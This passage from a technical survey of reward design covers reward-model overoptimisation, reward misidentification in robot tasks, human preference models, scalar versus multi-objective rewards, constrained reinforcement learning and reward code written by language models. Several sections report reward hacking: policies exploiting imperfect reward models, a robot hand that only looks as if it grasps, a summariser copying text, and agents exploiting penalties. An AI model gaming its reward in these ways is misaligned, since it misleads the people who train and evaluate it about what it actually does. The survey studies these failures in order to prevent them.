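A policy that trains for long enough against an imperfect reward model finds behaviour that the model overrates. The predicted reward keeps rising while true quality levels off and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

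They used reinforcement learning and also a simpler method called best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. With d as the square root of the KL from the initial policy, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly the gain turns into a loss. This β is unrelated to the penalty weight above. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, where the KL is four times as large. The team chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

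Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the reward model may keep favoring length well after it has stopped helping. Random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall. If its score were the true quality plus independent noise of the same variance, with both normally distributed, half of any gain in the score would be real and quality would keep rising.

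Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the fall in the gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. Larger policies did not over-optimise more than smaller ones. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, since it did not improve the gold score at any given KL distance. The team warns that this result may depend on the training settings.

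Collecting fresh comparisons should help more. If the developer divides the same distance into k rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the second formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k. This assumes α and β stay the same from round to round, which the team did not test.

Dropping the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that models trained with DPO and similar methods also get better and then worse as they move away from the reference model. The formula for reinforcement learning fits these results well when another language model's verdicts replace the gold score. Correcting for length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

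The 2022 experiments left it unclear how the safe distance depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a simple rule from an idealised model: with M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Extra comparisons also bring steeply diminishing returns, since increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%.

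Aouad and colleagues tested the rule over that range, again replacing the human judges with a gold model, which had 70 billion parameters. The rule explained 97–99% of the variation in the peak gold score when the answers had no noise. For the smallest reward model, log M alone did almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the general finding that gains grow very slowly. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy.

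Developers have several other remedies. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends combining limits on the policy's drift with changes to the reward, such as capping it, because neither is enough alone. Other methods lower the reward where the reward model is uncertain, or retrain that model on behaviour it scored too highly. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that correcting one known fault, such as favouring long answers, can lead the policy to exploit others instead.

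### Accurate models that reward the wrong thing

A reward model can predict preferences accurately and still be useless for training. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks. A program that knew the true reward made the comparisons. The researchers tested each reward model on new pairs and then used it to train a policy.

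| Task | Correct on new pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly every example. Its distance from the mouth was therefore correlated with its position along that line, and the reward model learned to reward position instead of distance. It gave a higher reward to a spoon that went past the mouth and behind the person's head. In the reaching task, the robot learned to spin its arm very fast because speed was slightly correlated with reward in the data.

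The reward models scored these failed policies above the ones trained on the true reward, so the learning algorithm had successfully optimized the reward it was given. The test accuracy was misleading because the test pairs, like the training pairs, came from behaviour that included no fast spinning. One reward model with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5%.

Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, generally helped. It made no difference in the feeding task, where the model needed the misleading input. Hiding relevant inputs did great harm. When the reward model had no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and success fell from 97% to 4%. A penalty for moving away from the training data made the results worse, because the agent found ways to exploit the penalty too.

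*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) addresses the same problem when all the comparisons come from a fixed dataset. Tien and colleagues suggest using varied data and asking further questions during training, which would have shown the judge a spinning arm. However, they chose their three tasks because the problem occurs in them, so the results don't show how common it is.

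Human judges also introduce errors. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) reviews a benchmark in which two leading methods did well only when the simulated judge made no errors. It also describes a summarising system that learned to copy sentences from its source because its judges preferred copied text. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. More data would not fix that, because the judges preferred clips of this behaviour.

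### What people compare

As Christiano and colleagues apply it, the Bradley-Terry formula assumes that people compare clips by adding up the reward in each. Suppose each step in the corridor gives a reward of −1, with no discounting. One clip shows an agent walking from cell 0 to cell 2, and another shows it walking from cell 2 back to cell 0. Both have a return of −2, so the formula predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. But almost everyone would prefer the first, because the agent is approaching the goal.

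Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V*(start) − [reward in the clip + V*(end)]

where V* is the return from following the best policy. The clip that approaches the goal has a regret of −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0. The one that retreats has a regret of −2 − (−2 − 4) = 4. With regret in place of summed reward, the formula gives the first clip a 98% chance.

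Knox and colleagues tested both accounts on 1,812 judgements from 50 people who had learned the rules and payoffs of a delivery game. The regret model predicted people's choices modestly better, giving them a typical probability of 57%, compared with 54% for the summed-reward model and 50% for guessing. With about 180 comparisons or more, both models led to nearly optimal policies, but with 90 or fewer, the regret model did so more often.

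Comparing clips by summed reward also leaves more of the reward function undetermined, even with unlimited data. If two clips have the same length, adding a constant to every step's reward raises both returns equally and changes no prediction. But when reaching the goal ends the episode, the constant can make it best never to reach the goal, as with the rewards that AIRL recovers. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem because they had removed early endings from their tasks.

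In another example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action earns 0, while a gamble has an even chance of losing 10 or winning some amount W. The gamble is worth taking only if W is more than 10. A person who always picks the clip with the higher reward will prefer a win to the safe action and the safe action to a loss, whether W is 9 or 11, so we can't tell from the comparisons which action is best. Occasional errors help in theory, because their frequency depends on W. But under the Bradley-Terry formula, the person would choose the safe action over a win about once in 8,000 comparisons if W is 9 and once in 60,000 if it is 11, which is far too rare to measure.

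*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people judge by regret but the program assumes they judge by summed reward. In the corridor, the program would learn a reward of 0 for each step right and −2 for each step left. An agent trained on this reward would still walk to the goal, but it would fail if the goal moved, as it would with the step rewards inferred from demonstrations.

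The regret model requires the best possible return under every candidate reward, which is difficult to compute. It also assumes that people recognise the best behaviour when they see it. *SP3O* (2026) takes a middle position, assuming that people judge a clip partly by how they expect the current policy to continue.

A designer can also change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) trained people to judge by either summed reward or regret, and their answers then closely followed the chosen model. When people applied the training to a new task, their answers no longer followed one of the two models, possibly because they were tired. Rewording the question was easier but worked only in some settings.

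The choice of model has mattered little for chatbots because their training treats each answer as a single step, and in that case the main training method follows from either assumption. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect the choice to matter more when language models learn tasks with many steps.

### Safety without a known task reward

Potential-based shaping provably keeps the best policies for an existing task reward. A reward learned from comparisons replaces the task reward, so there is no original reward whose best policies it could be proven to keep. Bahrpeyma's classification of the methods includes this distinction between shaping a task reward and replacing it.

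Some proofs exist, but they cover other questions. Abdelkareem and colleagues describe an algorithm that is proven to find a nearly optimal policy given enough comparisons. The number of comparisons it needs grows with the square of the number of states, which rules it out for a robot with a camera. The proof also assumes that people's answers follow a certain pattern, so the guarantee would not help with judges who prefer copied summaries.

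A limit on KL protects in a different way, by restricting how far the policy can move from the reference policy, whatever the reward model's faults. Aouad and colleagues prove that under a limit of K nats, average true quality can rise by at most σ√(2K), if quality under the reference policy has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. By the same argument with the sign reversed, average quality can fall by at most the same amount, which is two standard deviations for a limit of 2 nats.

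The assumption of a normal distribution leaves out rare disasters. Suppose the reference policy does something terrible once in a million attempts. A policy that does it once in ten attempts, and otherwise behaves the same, is only about 1.06 nats away. A budget that protects average quality fairly well could therefore permit a policy that no one would want to release.

The remaining evidence has to come from watching the trained policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises developers to check the final system with new human judgements, prompts designed to make it fail and separate safety tests, because a high score from the reward model isn't enough. The new judgements should cover the final policy's behaviour, since comparisons of earlier behaviour can miss a fault like the spinning arm. Even these checks can miss a disaster that happens once in a million attempts.

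Comparisons suit tasks such as writing, summarising or animating a simulated figure, where a person can judge an attempt quickly, judges remain available throughout training, and a bad result does little harm. They are a weak basis for controlling a machine that could injure someone. The designer of such a machine needs at least one safety requirement that doesn't depend on the reward model.

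## Behaviour with several requirements: weights, constraints and sets of trade-offs

A machine that could injure someone must be safe as well as do its job, and many jobs have several aims of their own. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a driverless taxi that should be safe, on time and economical with energy. A single reward has to combine these aims, so the designer must decide how much of one is worth giving up for another. The designer can weight the aims and add them up, or set thresholds for some and maximise the rest. A third option is to train an agent for many trade-offs and let the user choose among them.

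### When a single reward can express a goal

Reinforcement learning usually assumes that one number per step is enough. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis makes this assumption explicit, holding that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward.

Bowling and colleagues worked out when this is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries that produce different histories with known probabilities. They prove that a Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the latest step, can represent these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

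- **Completeness.** For any two lotteries X and Y, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** Someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- **Independence.** Someone who prefers X to Y also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to the same toss between Y and Z, even if the coin is biased.
- **Continuity.** If Y ranks between X and Z, some lottery between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
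- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which may depend on that step but not on the histories.

The first four are the classical axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which guarantee that every history has a score and that the person prefers the lottery with the higher expected score. The fifth makes it possible to split the score into steps:

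u(history) = r(first step) + γ(first step) · u(rest of the history)

The theorem has a computer-checked proof in Lean, so the open question is which real goals meet its conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that these conditions exclude goals with incomparable values. For example, someone who can't rank justice against mercy, and doesn't find them equally good either, violates the completeness condition.

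Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found simple tasks that no Markov reward can express. One is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. A smaller example has two states, each with actions 1 and 2, and the agent should choose a different action in each state. Suppose the agent alternates between the states whatever it does. Over a run it collects a total of X₁ or X₂ in the first state and Y₁ or Y₂ in the second, depending on its actions there:

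| Action in first state | Action in second state | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Yes | X₁ + Y₂ |
| 2 | 1 | Yes | X₂ + Y₁ |
| 1 | 1 | No | X₁ + Y₁ |
| 2 | 2 | No | X₂ + Y₂ |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to the same amount as the returns of the two unacceptable ones. No choice of rewards can therefore give both acceptable policies higher returns than both unacceptable ones.

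This task violates temporal γ-indifference because the right action in one state depends on what the agent does in the other. The designer can fix this by adding the previous action to the state and giving a reward of 1 whenever the agent chooses a different action.

Goals that penalise risk can need the same fix. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive either 0 or 1. If the goal is to maximise the average total minus more than twice its variance, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the first number, so that the total is always 1. The agent can do this only if its state records the first number.

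Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. Like classic inverse reinforcement learning, the algorithm needs a full list of states and transition probabilities. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them.

### The dispute over scalar reward

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) argues that intelligence and its abilities can arise from maximising a reward in a rich environment, which is a different claim from the reward hypothesis. A squirrel that tries to avoid hunger needs perception to identify good nuts, memory to find the ones it has stored and social skills to mislead thieves. Even a reward of 1 for each round pebble collected could lead an agent to learn about tides, persuade people to help and set up a pebble-collecting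 company.

They think a scalar reward (a single number) can represent a weighted combination of aims, and that learning with several objectives is a special case whose solutions don't usually generalise.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that a single reward is the special case, since a method that handles any number of rewards also handles one. They argue that keeping rewards separate also has practical advantages. An agent that has learned about each aim can adapt quickly when priorities change and can explain a mistake by the trade-off behind it, whereas an agent that received only the total has no information about its parts. They also worry that an agent like the pebble collector, which maximises one number without limit, may harm people in the process.

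Vamplew and colleagues also point to animals, which have separate drives such as hunger, thirst and avoiding pain. This evidence is less decisive because, as they acknowledge, evolution produced those drives by selecting for reproductive success alone.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Silver and colleagues ask what an agent would learn from a given reward, which doesn't help a designer choose one. If a goal is fixed and meets the five conditions, a single numerical reward can in principle express it. But Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that this reward may not be simple enough for a person to write.

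### What weighted sums miss

Suppose an agent has only three possible policies, with these scores for speed and safety:

| Policy | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

If speed has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, A scores 10w, B scores 10(1 − w) and C always scores 4. Either A or B always scores at least 5, so the agent never chooses C, whatever the weights. A designer who gradually raises w will see the agent switch directly from B to A at 0.5. According to Vamplew and colleagues, any policy in a concave part of the Pareto front, the set of Pareto-optimal policies, can go unchosen in the same way.

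This doesn't matter if the designer cares only about averages. An agent that follows A in 60% of episodes and B in 40% averages 6 for speed and 4 for safety, so it is as safe as C and faster. But each of its episodes is either completely unsafe or completely slow, so C is the only choice if every episode has to be acceptable.

A single reward can still select C, for example if the designer gives the agent the lower of its two scores at the end of each episode. C would then earn 4, while A, B and any mixture of them would earn 0. The state would have to include the scores so far, since the reward depends on the whole episode. The example is therefore an argument against weighted sums, not against scalar rewards in general.

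Knox and colleagues describe a similar problem with taxis rewarded for the share of the route they cover. A taxi that always stops halfway earns the same average return as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, though most passengers would much prefer the second.

### Driving rewards that tolerate crashes

Weights can also be badly wrong without anyone noticing. Knox and colleagues collected 19 papers for their review of driving rewards and studied ten in detail, usually with help from the papers' authors. A reward that fails any of the first four of their eight checks has a fault, while failing one of the last four is a warning sign.

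| What to check for | Finding or example from driving |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | At least 13 of the 19 papers used shaping, such as a penalty for changing lanes |
| A ranking that people would reject | Seven of nine rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Too much tolerance of risk | None of the nine required safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
| Loopholes the agent can learn | A racing car stayed in the centre of the track instead of taking the best line |
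| Missing aims | A reward for progress that ignores passengers' comfort |
| Aims counted twice | Separate penalties for collisions and repair costs both count damage to the car |
| Design by trial and error | All eight papers whose authors described their process |
| An incomplete description of the task | Nine of the ten papers studied in detail |

For the second check, the team compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* shows how a reward can wrongly favour the crash. If each step of progress gives 1 and a crash gives −1, a car that makes four steps and then crashes has a return of 3, while a parked car has 0. One of the published rewards, from a 2019 paper by Min and colleagues, gives 1 per step for driving at 80 km/h and −10 for a collision, so ten steps at that speed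 offset a crash.

The third check finds the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. Suppose the reward is 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. These rewards rank the three outcomes correctly, but a car that crashes on one trip in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so driving beats staying parked. The break-even rate is one crash in six trips. If each trip is 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 55 km. To lower the break-even rate to one crash per million kilometres, the designer would need a penalty of about 1,000,000, or 100,000 times the reward for a successful trip.

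A car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 would score higher by driving than by staying parked, even under the strictest of the nine published rewards. The crash rate for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. One of the nine was written for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The papers date from 2017 to 2020, so current practice may be better.

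One possible argument for small penalties is that an untrained agent facing a large one may learn never to move. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the agent improves. They leave testing these ideas to others.

They also suggest measuring every aim in money, so that the designer doesn't have to invent weights. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. At that price, a trip worth $20 would justify at most about a 1 in 580,000 risk of death. This makes the trade-off explicit, although some aims, such as obeying the law, are hard to price.

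### Searching for weights

Roy and colleagues measured how much harder it gets to find good weights as requirements are added. They worked at the video game company Ubisoft on characters that have to reach a goal while behaving in certain ways. In a small arena, the agent had to look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. The reward was

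task reward − w₁ · (not looking) − w₂ · (in lava) − w₃ · (out of energy)

where each bracket is 1 on steps when the problem occurs and 0 otherwise. The task reward was 1 for reaching the goal, plus a small shaping reward for getting closer.

The team tried seven values for each weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the task reward. For each combination, they trained an agent for 3 million steps and tested it in 1,000 episodes.

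| Requirements | Training runs | Policies that met them and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

The agent ignores a requirement if its weight is too low and neglects the goal if the weight is too high. Looking at the marker hardly interferes with reaching the goal, so the agent met that requirement with all seven weights, but avoiding lava interferes much more.

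The largest search used just over a billion steps of experience, and with five requirements the same grid would need 16,807 runs. An experienced designer would search more cleverly, and good weights may lie between the grid values. Even so, the results are strong evidence that tuning weights by hand becomes impractical after two or three demanding requirements.

### Thresholds instead of weights

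Roy and colleagues recommend constrained reinforcement learning, in which the agent maximises the task reward subject to limits on other quantities. Their method works as follows:

1. For each requirement, the designer writes an indicator, a function that gives 1 on steps where a certain behaviour occurs and 0 on other steps.
2. The designer sets a limit on the indicator's average. This average is the share of steps on which the behaviour occurs, so a limit of 0.01 for lava allows the agent to be in lava 1% of the time.
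3. The algorithm gives each indicator a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, and trains the policy on the task reward minus the weighted indicators.
4. At regular intervals, it measures how often each behaviour has occurred recently. It raises the multiplier if the share is over the limit and lowers it, to no less than zero, if the share is under. Training then continues with the new weights.

In its basic form, the update in step 4 is

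λ ← max(0, λ + η · (measured share − limit))

where λ is the multiplier and η sets the size of the adjustment. The designer chooses the limits, which have a plain meaning, and the algorithm finds the weights. With costs in arbitrary units, it is hard to know what limit to set. In one earlier project, researchers first had to train an agent without constraints to find a sensible range.

The same idea works for a minimum, such as an average safety of at least 4 in the example with policies A, B and C. The agent now maximises speed + λ · safety, so A scores 10, B scores 10λ and C scores 4 + 4λ. When λ is below 1, the agent follows A, which is too unsafe, so λ rises. When λ is above 1, the agent follows B, which is safer than necessary, so λ falls. As a result, λ ends up moving around 1. The best policy that meets the requirement follows A 60% of the time and B 40%, for an average speed of 6.

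No fixed weights make that mixture the unique best choice. At λ = 1, every mixture of A and B scores the same, and at any other value the agent should follow only one of them. This is why the best policy under a constraint sometimes has to act at random.

A constraint can also express a goal that no scalar reward can. Bowling and colleagues show that constrained goals can violate independence, as the three policies illustrate. A designer who wants the most speed with an average safety of at least 4 prefers C to A, because A is not safe enough. But suppose the agent follows B in half of its episodes. Combining B with C averages 2 for speed and 7 for safety, while combining it with A averages 5 for both. Both combinations are safe enough and the one with A is faster, so the designer's preference reverses.

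### Making the constraints work together

The first of two difficulties with the basic method was that a multiplier can keep growing if the agent takes a long time to meet a requirement. To test this, Roy and colleagues gave an agent an impossible requirement, never to touch the ground, and replaced it with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps. The multiplier grew so large that training broke down. They solved the problem by scaling the multipliers so that their sum plus the weight on the task reward is always 1.

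The second difficulty appeared when they combined five requirements: the original three, a speed limit and staying on the ground at least 60% of the time. The agent could meet each one separately and still reach the goal. With all five, it settled into a trivial behaviour that met the requirements but didn't do the task, and it could hardly change that behaviour without breaking a requirement.

The team therefore added success as a sixth constraint, requiring the agent to reach the goal in 99% of episodes. In the final version, the multiplier for success can also increase the weight on the task reward. The shaping reward then guides the agent towards the goal even while the agent is breaking other requirements.

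| Training method, 10 million steps | Five requirements | Task |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | Not met | Learned very quickly |
| Five constraints | Met | Failed |
| Five constraints and a success constraint | Met | Learned |
| The same, with the success multiplier also weighting the task reward | Met | Learned much faster |

Each of these runs used about 1% as much experience as the search over 343 combinations and handled more requirements. The comparison somewhat favours the new method because each run in the search lasted only 3 million steps, and some might have succeeded with more time. The results are averages over five runs, and the method also worked with a second learning algorithm.

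The method also worked on a much larger map with buildings, mountains and pads that throw the agent into the air. The agent met four requirements there, but training took up to 50 million steps and the team lowered the success threshold to 80%. The method also requires training a separate value estimator for each constraint, and someone has to write a program that detects each behaviour.

The limits apply to averages, so they don't guarantee that every episode is acceptable. An agent that may spend 1% of its time in lava could spend one whole episode there and avoid it in the next 99. A designer who objects to this can define the indicator per episode, for example by marking any episode in which the agent touches lava.

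The agent also breaks the limits while it is learning, so a real machine needs some other protection, such as a simulator or a person who can intervene. Constraints are therefore most useful when a program can detect the unwanted behaviour, people can agree on an acceptable rate and early violations do no harm.

Researchers are also using constraints to train large models. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds them to GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used. It cites the Ubisoft study along with constrained methods for chatbots and for robots that follow written instructions.

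### Leaving the trade-off to the user

Sometimes nobody can set weights or limits before training, because people want different things or don't yet know what is possible. Multi-policy learning finds a set of policies that cover the useful trade-offs, and the user chooses one afterwards. Vamplew and colleagues propose a cycle in which people review the results of the chosen policy and switch to another if they don't like the trade-off, without retraining the agent.

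This is practical when priorities change often. Knox and colleagues give the example of fuel prices, which affect how much a car should slow down to save fuel. A program that has stored each policy's expected time and fuel use can recalculate every score at the new price and pick the best policy.

The number of trade-offs grows quickly with the number of aims. If weights must add up to 1 and are set in steps of 0.1, there are 11 combinations for two aims, 66 for three and 286 for four. Training a policy for each would soon take too much computation, so some methods train one network that takes the desired trade-off as an input.

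Roy uses this approach to design drug molecules. Chemists may not know in advance which combinations of properties exist. Roy's network receives a goal, which is a region of the possible scores, such as the region where molecules do about equally well on two properties. The user can therefore specify a compromise like policy C directly, whereas a network given a set of weights would tend to miss it.

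The network is a generative flow network, which learns to produce candidates with probability proportional to their reward. It therefore proposes many different good molecules, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a single best policy. Roy compares ways of specifying the trade-off on problems with two, three and four objectives, including some where the possible scores form a difficult shape. A goal cannot be met if no molecule has the requested combination, so Roy also has the program learn which goals to try.

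Sets of trade-offs suit drug design because a laboratory can test several candidates and choose among them later. They are less helpful when a machine has to act immediately and nobody is available to choose.

A program can also learn the trade-off from people. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) use comparisons and demonstrations to learn what each value means in a given setting and how much weight each person gives it. They test the method on a simulated firefighting task and on route choices in a road network based on Shanghai's. The road task is difficult because the values are correlated, so the same route can satisfy several of them. They combine the values in a weighted sum, so their model can't represent a person whose favourite is policy C.

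### Putting requirements in order

Some people don't want to give up any safety for speed, however large the gain. They can use a lexicographic ordering, which compares policies on the most important requirement first and uses the next one only to break ties, as a dictionary sorts words by first letter and then by second. Vamplew and colleagues note that a scalar value can't represent such an ordering.

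The reason is that it violates continuity. Suppose safety comes first. The best of three policies scores 10 for both safety and speed, the middle one scores 10 for safety and 0 for speed, and the worst scores 0 for safety and 10 for speed. Continuity requires some lottery between the best and the worst to be exactly as good as the middle one, but no such lottery exists. Any chance of the worst policy brings average safety below 10, which makes the lottery worse than the middle policy, and with no chance of the worst policy the lottery is better.

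A strict ordering is often too extreme. A car that ranks safety strictly above speed would give up any amount of speed for the slightest reduction in risk, so it might never move. Designers can avoid this by counting safety only up to a required level and then maximising speed, which amounts to a constraint on safety.

A weighted sum can approximate a priority ordering of requirements if the scores have known limits. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) does this for search agents, which are language models that look up information before answering. The reward is the answer's score plus 0.25 times a score for finding useful information, with both scores between 0 and 1. A fully correct answer gets at least 1 and a completely wrong one gets at most 0.25, so the correct answer always ranks higher. The order can still reverse for partly correct answers, because an answer that scores 0.5 with a perfect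 information score gets 0.75, while one that scores 0.6 with no useful information gets only 0.6.

The researchers chose the weight after trying several on 4,480 saved attempts, most of them from short training runs. They checked how often each weight reversed the ranking of two attempts at the same question. This required no new training, unlike the hundreds of runs in the Ubisoft search. The check can rule out weights that rank existing behaviour badly, but it can't show what an agent will learn to do when trained with the chosen weight.

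## Rewards written or judged by language models

A language model can save people some of the time they spend writing rewards, demonstrating tasks and comparing attempts. It can write reward code from a task description, produce worked answers for another model to copy, or judge which of two attempts is better. If a model could do all three for any task, a designer might not need to choose a method. Copying a model's answers is ordinary behavioural cloning, so the new questions are about models that write reward code, judge recordings of behaviour or grade text.

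### How Eureka writes reward code

Many systems that write reward code build on a loop that Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Eureka*. The designer supplies a description of the task, the part of the simulator's source code that lists variables such as fingertip positions, and a fitness function, which is a program that scores a trained policy. The loop then runs as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, each built from several named parts.
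2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a separate policy on each one that runs.
3. The fitness function scores the policies and so picks the best reward.
4. A program lists how each part of that reward, and the fitness score, changed during training.
5. GPT-4 receives the best reward with these figures and writes 16 revised versions.

The search lasts five rounds. Step 4 is included because a fitness score alone doesn't show why a reward failed. For example, if one part of the reward stays flat throughout training, GPT-4 can rescale or replace it. Without the figures from step 4, the average score on one benchmark's nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

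Ma and colleagues tested the method on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Its rewards matched or beat those written by the benchmarks' designers on 24 tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. They also trained a simulated hand to spin a pen in two stages, first turning the pen to random positions and then following a spinning pattern. A policy that skipped either stage couldn't complete a single spin.

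The comparison with people is biased in both directions. Ma and colleagues ran the search five times per task, so each winning reward came from up to 400 candidates, which favors the search. But the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which favors those. Starting the search from a human reward, even a poor one, gave better results than either the human reward or the ordinary search. Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which variables matter but are less skilled at turning them into a reward.

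### Adding a model that watches the result

Statistics on a reward's components don't show how a robot does its task. A humanoid that throws a package to its destination can succeed as often as one that pushes it there gently. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) reports that Eureka's rewards led to throwing when the instruction was to push. The paper's system, the Reward Design Agent, adds a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text.

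The model, GPT-5, first splits the instruction into subtasks and writes a part of the reward for each. After training, it uses images from three recordings of each policy to score every subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, and explains each score. The reward with the highest average goes into the next round, where GPT-5 can reword a subtask and revise the code.

In one round, the humanoid pushed the package by leaning its torso against it. GPT-5 identified the weak hand contact and wrote code that measured the contact of each hand and multiplied the reward for forward motion by the lower of the two values. Pushing with the torso alone would now earn no reward for forward motion. The policy had reached full success early in the search, but its alignment score, which measures how well it follows the instruction, was only 0.30. Later rounds raised this score to 0.68.

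Lee and colleagues used 12 tabletop tasks and four humanoid tasks, and gave Eureka the same language model and training budget:

| Reward | Tabletop alignment | Tabletop success | Humanoid alignment | Humanoid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written dense reward | 0.68 | 74% | 0.25 | 8% |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 87% | 0.47 | Slightly above 42% |
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 90% | 0.70 | 42% |

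A plain success test did worst on the tabletop tasks, with a 17% success rate. Giving the model recordings seems to improve alignment much more than splitting the task into subtasks. In tests on the package task and a charger-plugging task, recordings raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82, while subtasks added only 0.02.

The alignment scores come from another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, rather than from people. Using a different model from the one that selects the rewards reduces the risk of bias, but both models may miss the same errors. The benchmarks' own success tests don't have this problem, and they show no advantage for the Reward Design Agent on the humanoid tasks. The Reward Design Agent also had trouble when subtasks conflicted. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the agent being trained from trying to throw it.

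### Cheap to write, expensive to test

Other systems improve the search. Eureka revises only the best reward from the latest round, so one bad round can set back the search. *R²E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five best rewards found so far and prompts the model in three roles: one proposes unusual rewards, one makes small stabilising changes and one combines two good rewards. The first role writes 12 of the 16 candidates in the second round and none in the last.

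They compared R²E with earlier systems, including *RF-Agent* (2026), which organises the search as a tree. On the scale they used for six of their 14 tasks, 0 is the result of training on a sparse reward and 1 the result of the benchmark's hand-written reward. One task, opening a cabinet drawer, has a large effect on the averages:

| System | Average over six tasks | Average without the cabinet |
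|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| R²E | 2.49 | 1.36 |

The hand-written reward did very badly on the cabinet, so R²E's perfect result there counts as about eight times the human level. On the other five tasks, its lead over Eureka is much smaller.

A better language model can also partly make up for a simpler search. On a task of turning an object in a robot hand, R²E scored 9.0 and Eureka, which uses a simpler search, scored 4.9 when both used Qwen3-Max. With GPT-5.4, R²E scored 9.6 and Eureka scored 7.9. With a small coding model, both scored below 1.

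The language model cost less than one yuan (about $0.14) per task. Training 80 policies to test its rewards took 46 minutes to 12 hours on four graphics cards. The Reward Design Agent needed 20–40 hours of processor time for a tabletop task and 240–360 hours for a humanoid task. Using fewer candidates saves time but worsens the result. When the task was to take the cap off a pen, R²E's success rate was 39% with 16 candidates, 90% with 80 and 95% with 120.

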